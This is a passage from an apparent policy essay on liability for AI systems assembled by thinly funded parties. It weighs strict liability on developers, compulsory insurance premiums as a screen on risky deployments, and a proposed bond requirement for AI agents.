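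### Why assembled AI is different

These studies suggest that strict liability for large AI companies could push risky assembly toward people like E if assemblers aren't required to have money or insurance. Allied Chemical needed a plant, workers and a willing partner to move its Kepone production, but a company that wanted to distance itself from a dangerous agent would need only a contractor with a laptop and a rented server. Much of the shift would also happen without any plan to evade liability, because anyone can already download a model and a scaffold.

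Training a frontier model costs so much that it is much harder to move to a thinly funded firm than less expensive work is. This is a point in favor of the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill, which puts liability on developers that have carried out very large training runs. The bill would not stop a developer from paying out its profits and keeping few assets, so the developer would still need insurance or capital to cover damages.

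The comparison with spills and leaks is also weak. Chemical spills injured people every year, so insurers could learn which plants were dangerous and researchers could see whether the law worked. Nobody has similar records for AI catastrophes. Unlike a leaking well in Texas, E's system could also move to a server abroad within hours.

Even so, a modest amount of compulsory cover could matter a great deal to an assembler with little money. Suppose E had to carry $50 million of cover, about the most that Trout and colleagues found in policies written for AI. At a 1% yearly risk of disaster, the premium would be at least $500,000, ten times what E has, so the system would never run. At the 1-in-50,000 risk assumed earlier, the same cover would cost about $1,000, and E could go ahead. The policy would pay little of a $2 billion loss, but the premium would still stop the riskier system and allow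 the safer one if the insurer could tell them apart.

Eric Alston, a legal scholar at the University of Wyoming, proposes a bond for agents whose owners are unreachable or have little money. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), automated penalties would collect from money posted in advance, so nobody would have to find and sue a solvent defendant. But the bond requirement works only if somebody refuses service to agents without one. Texas could withhold a producer's permission to operate, but E needs no permit to run a scaffold. C and D could demand proof of a bond before providing the hosted parts of the system. An assembler who ran open-weight models on their own computer would face no such check until the agent tried to use a bank, website or other service that required a bond.
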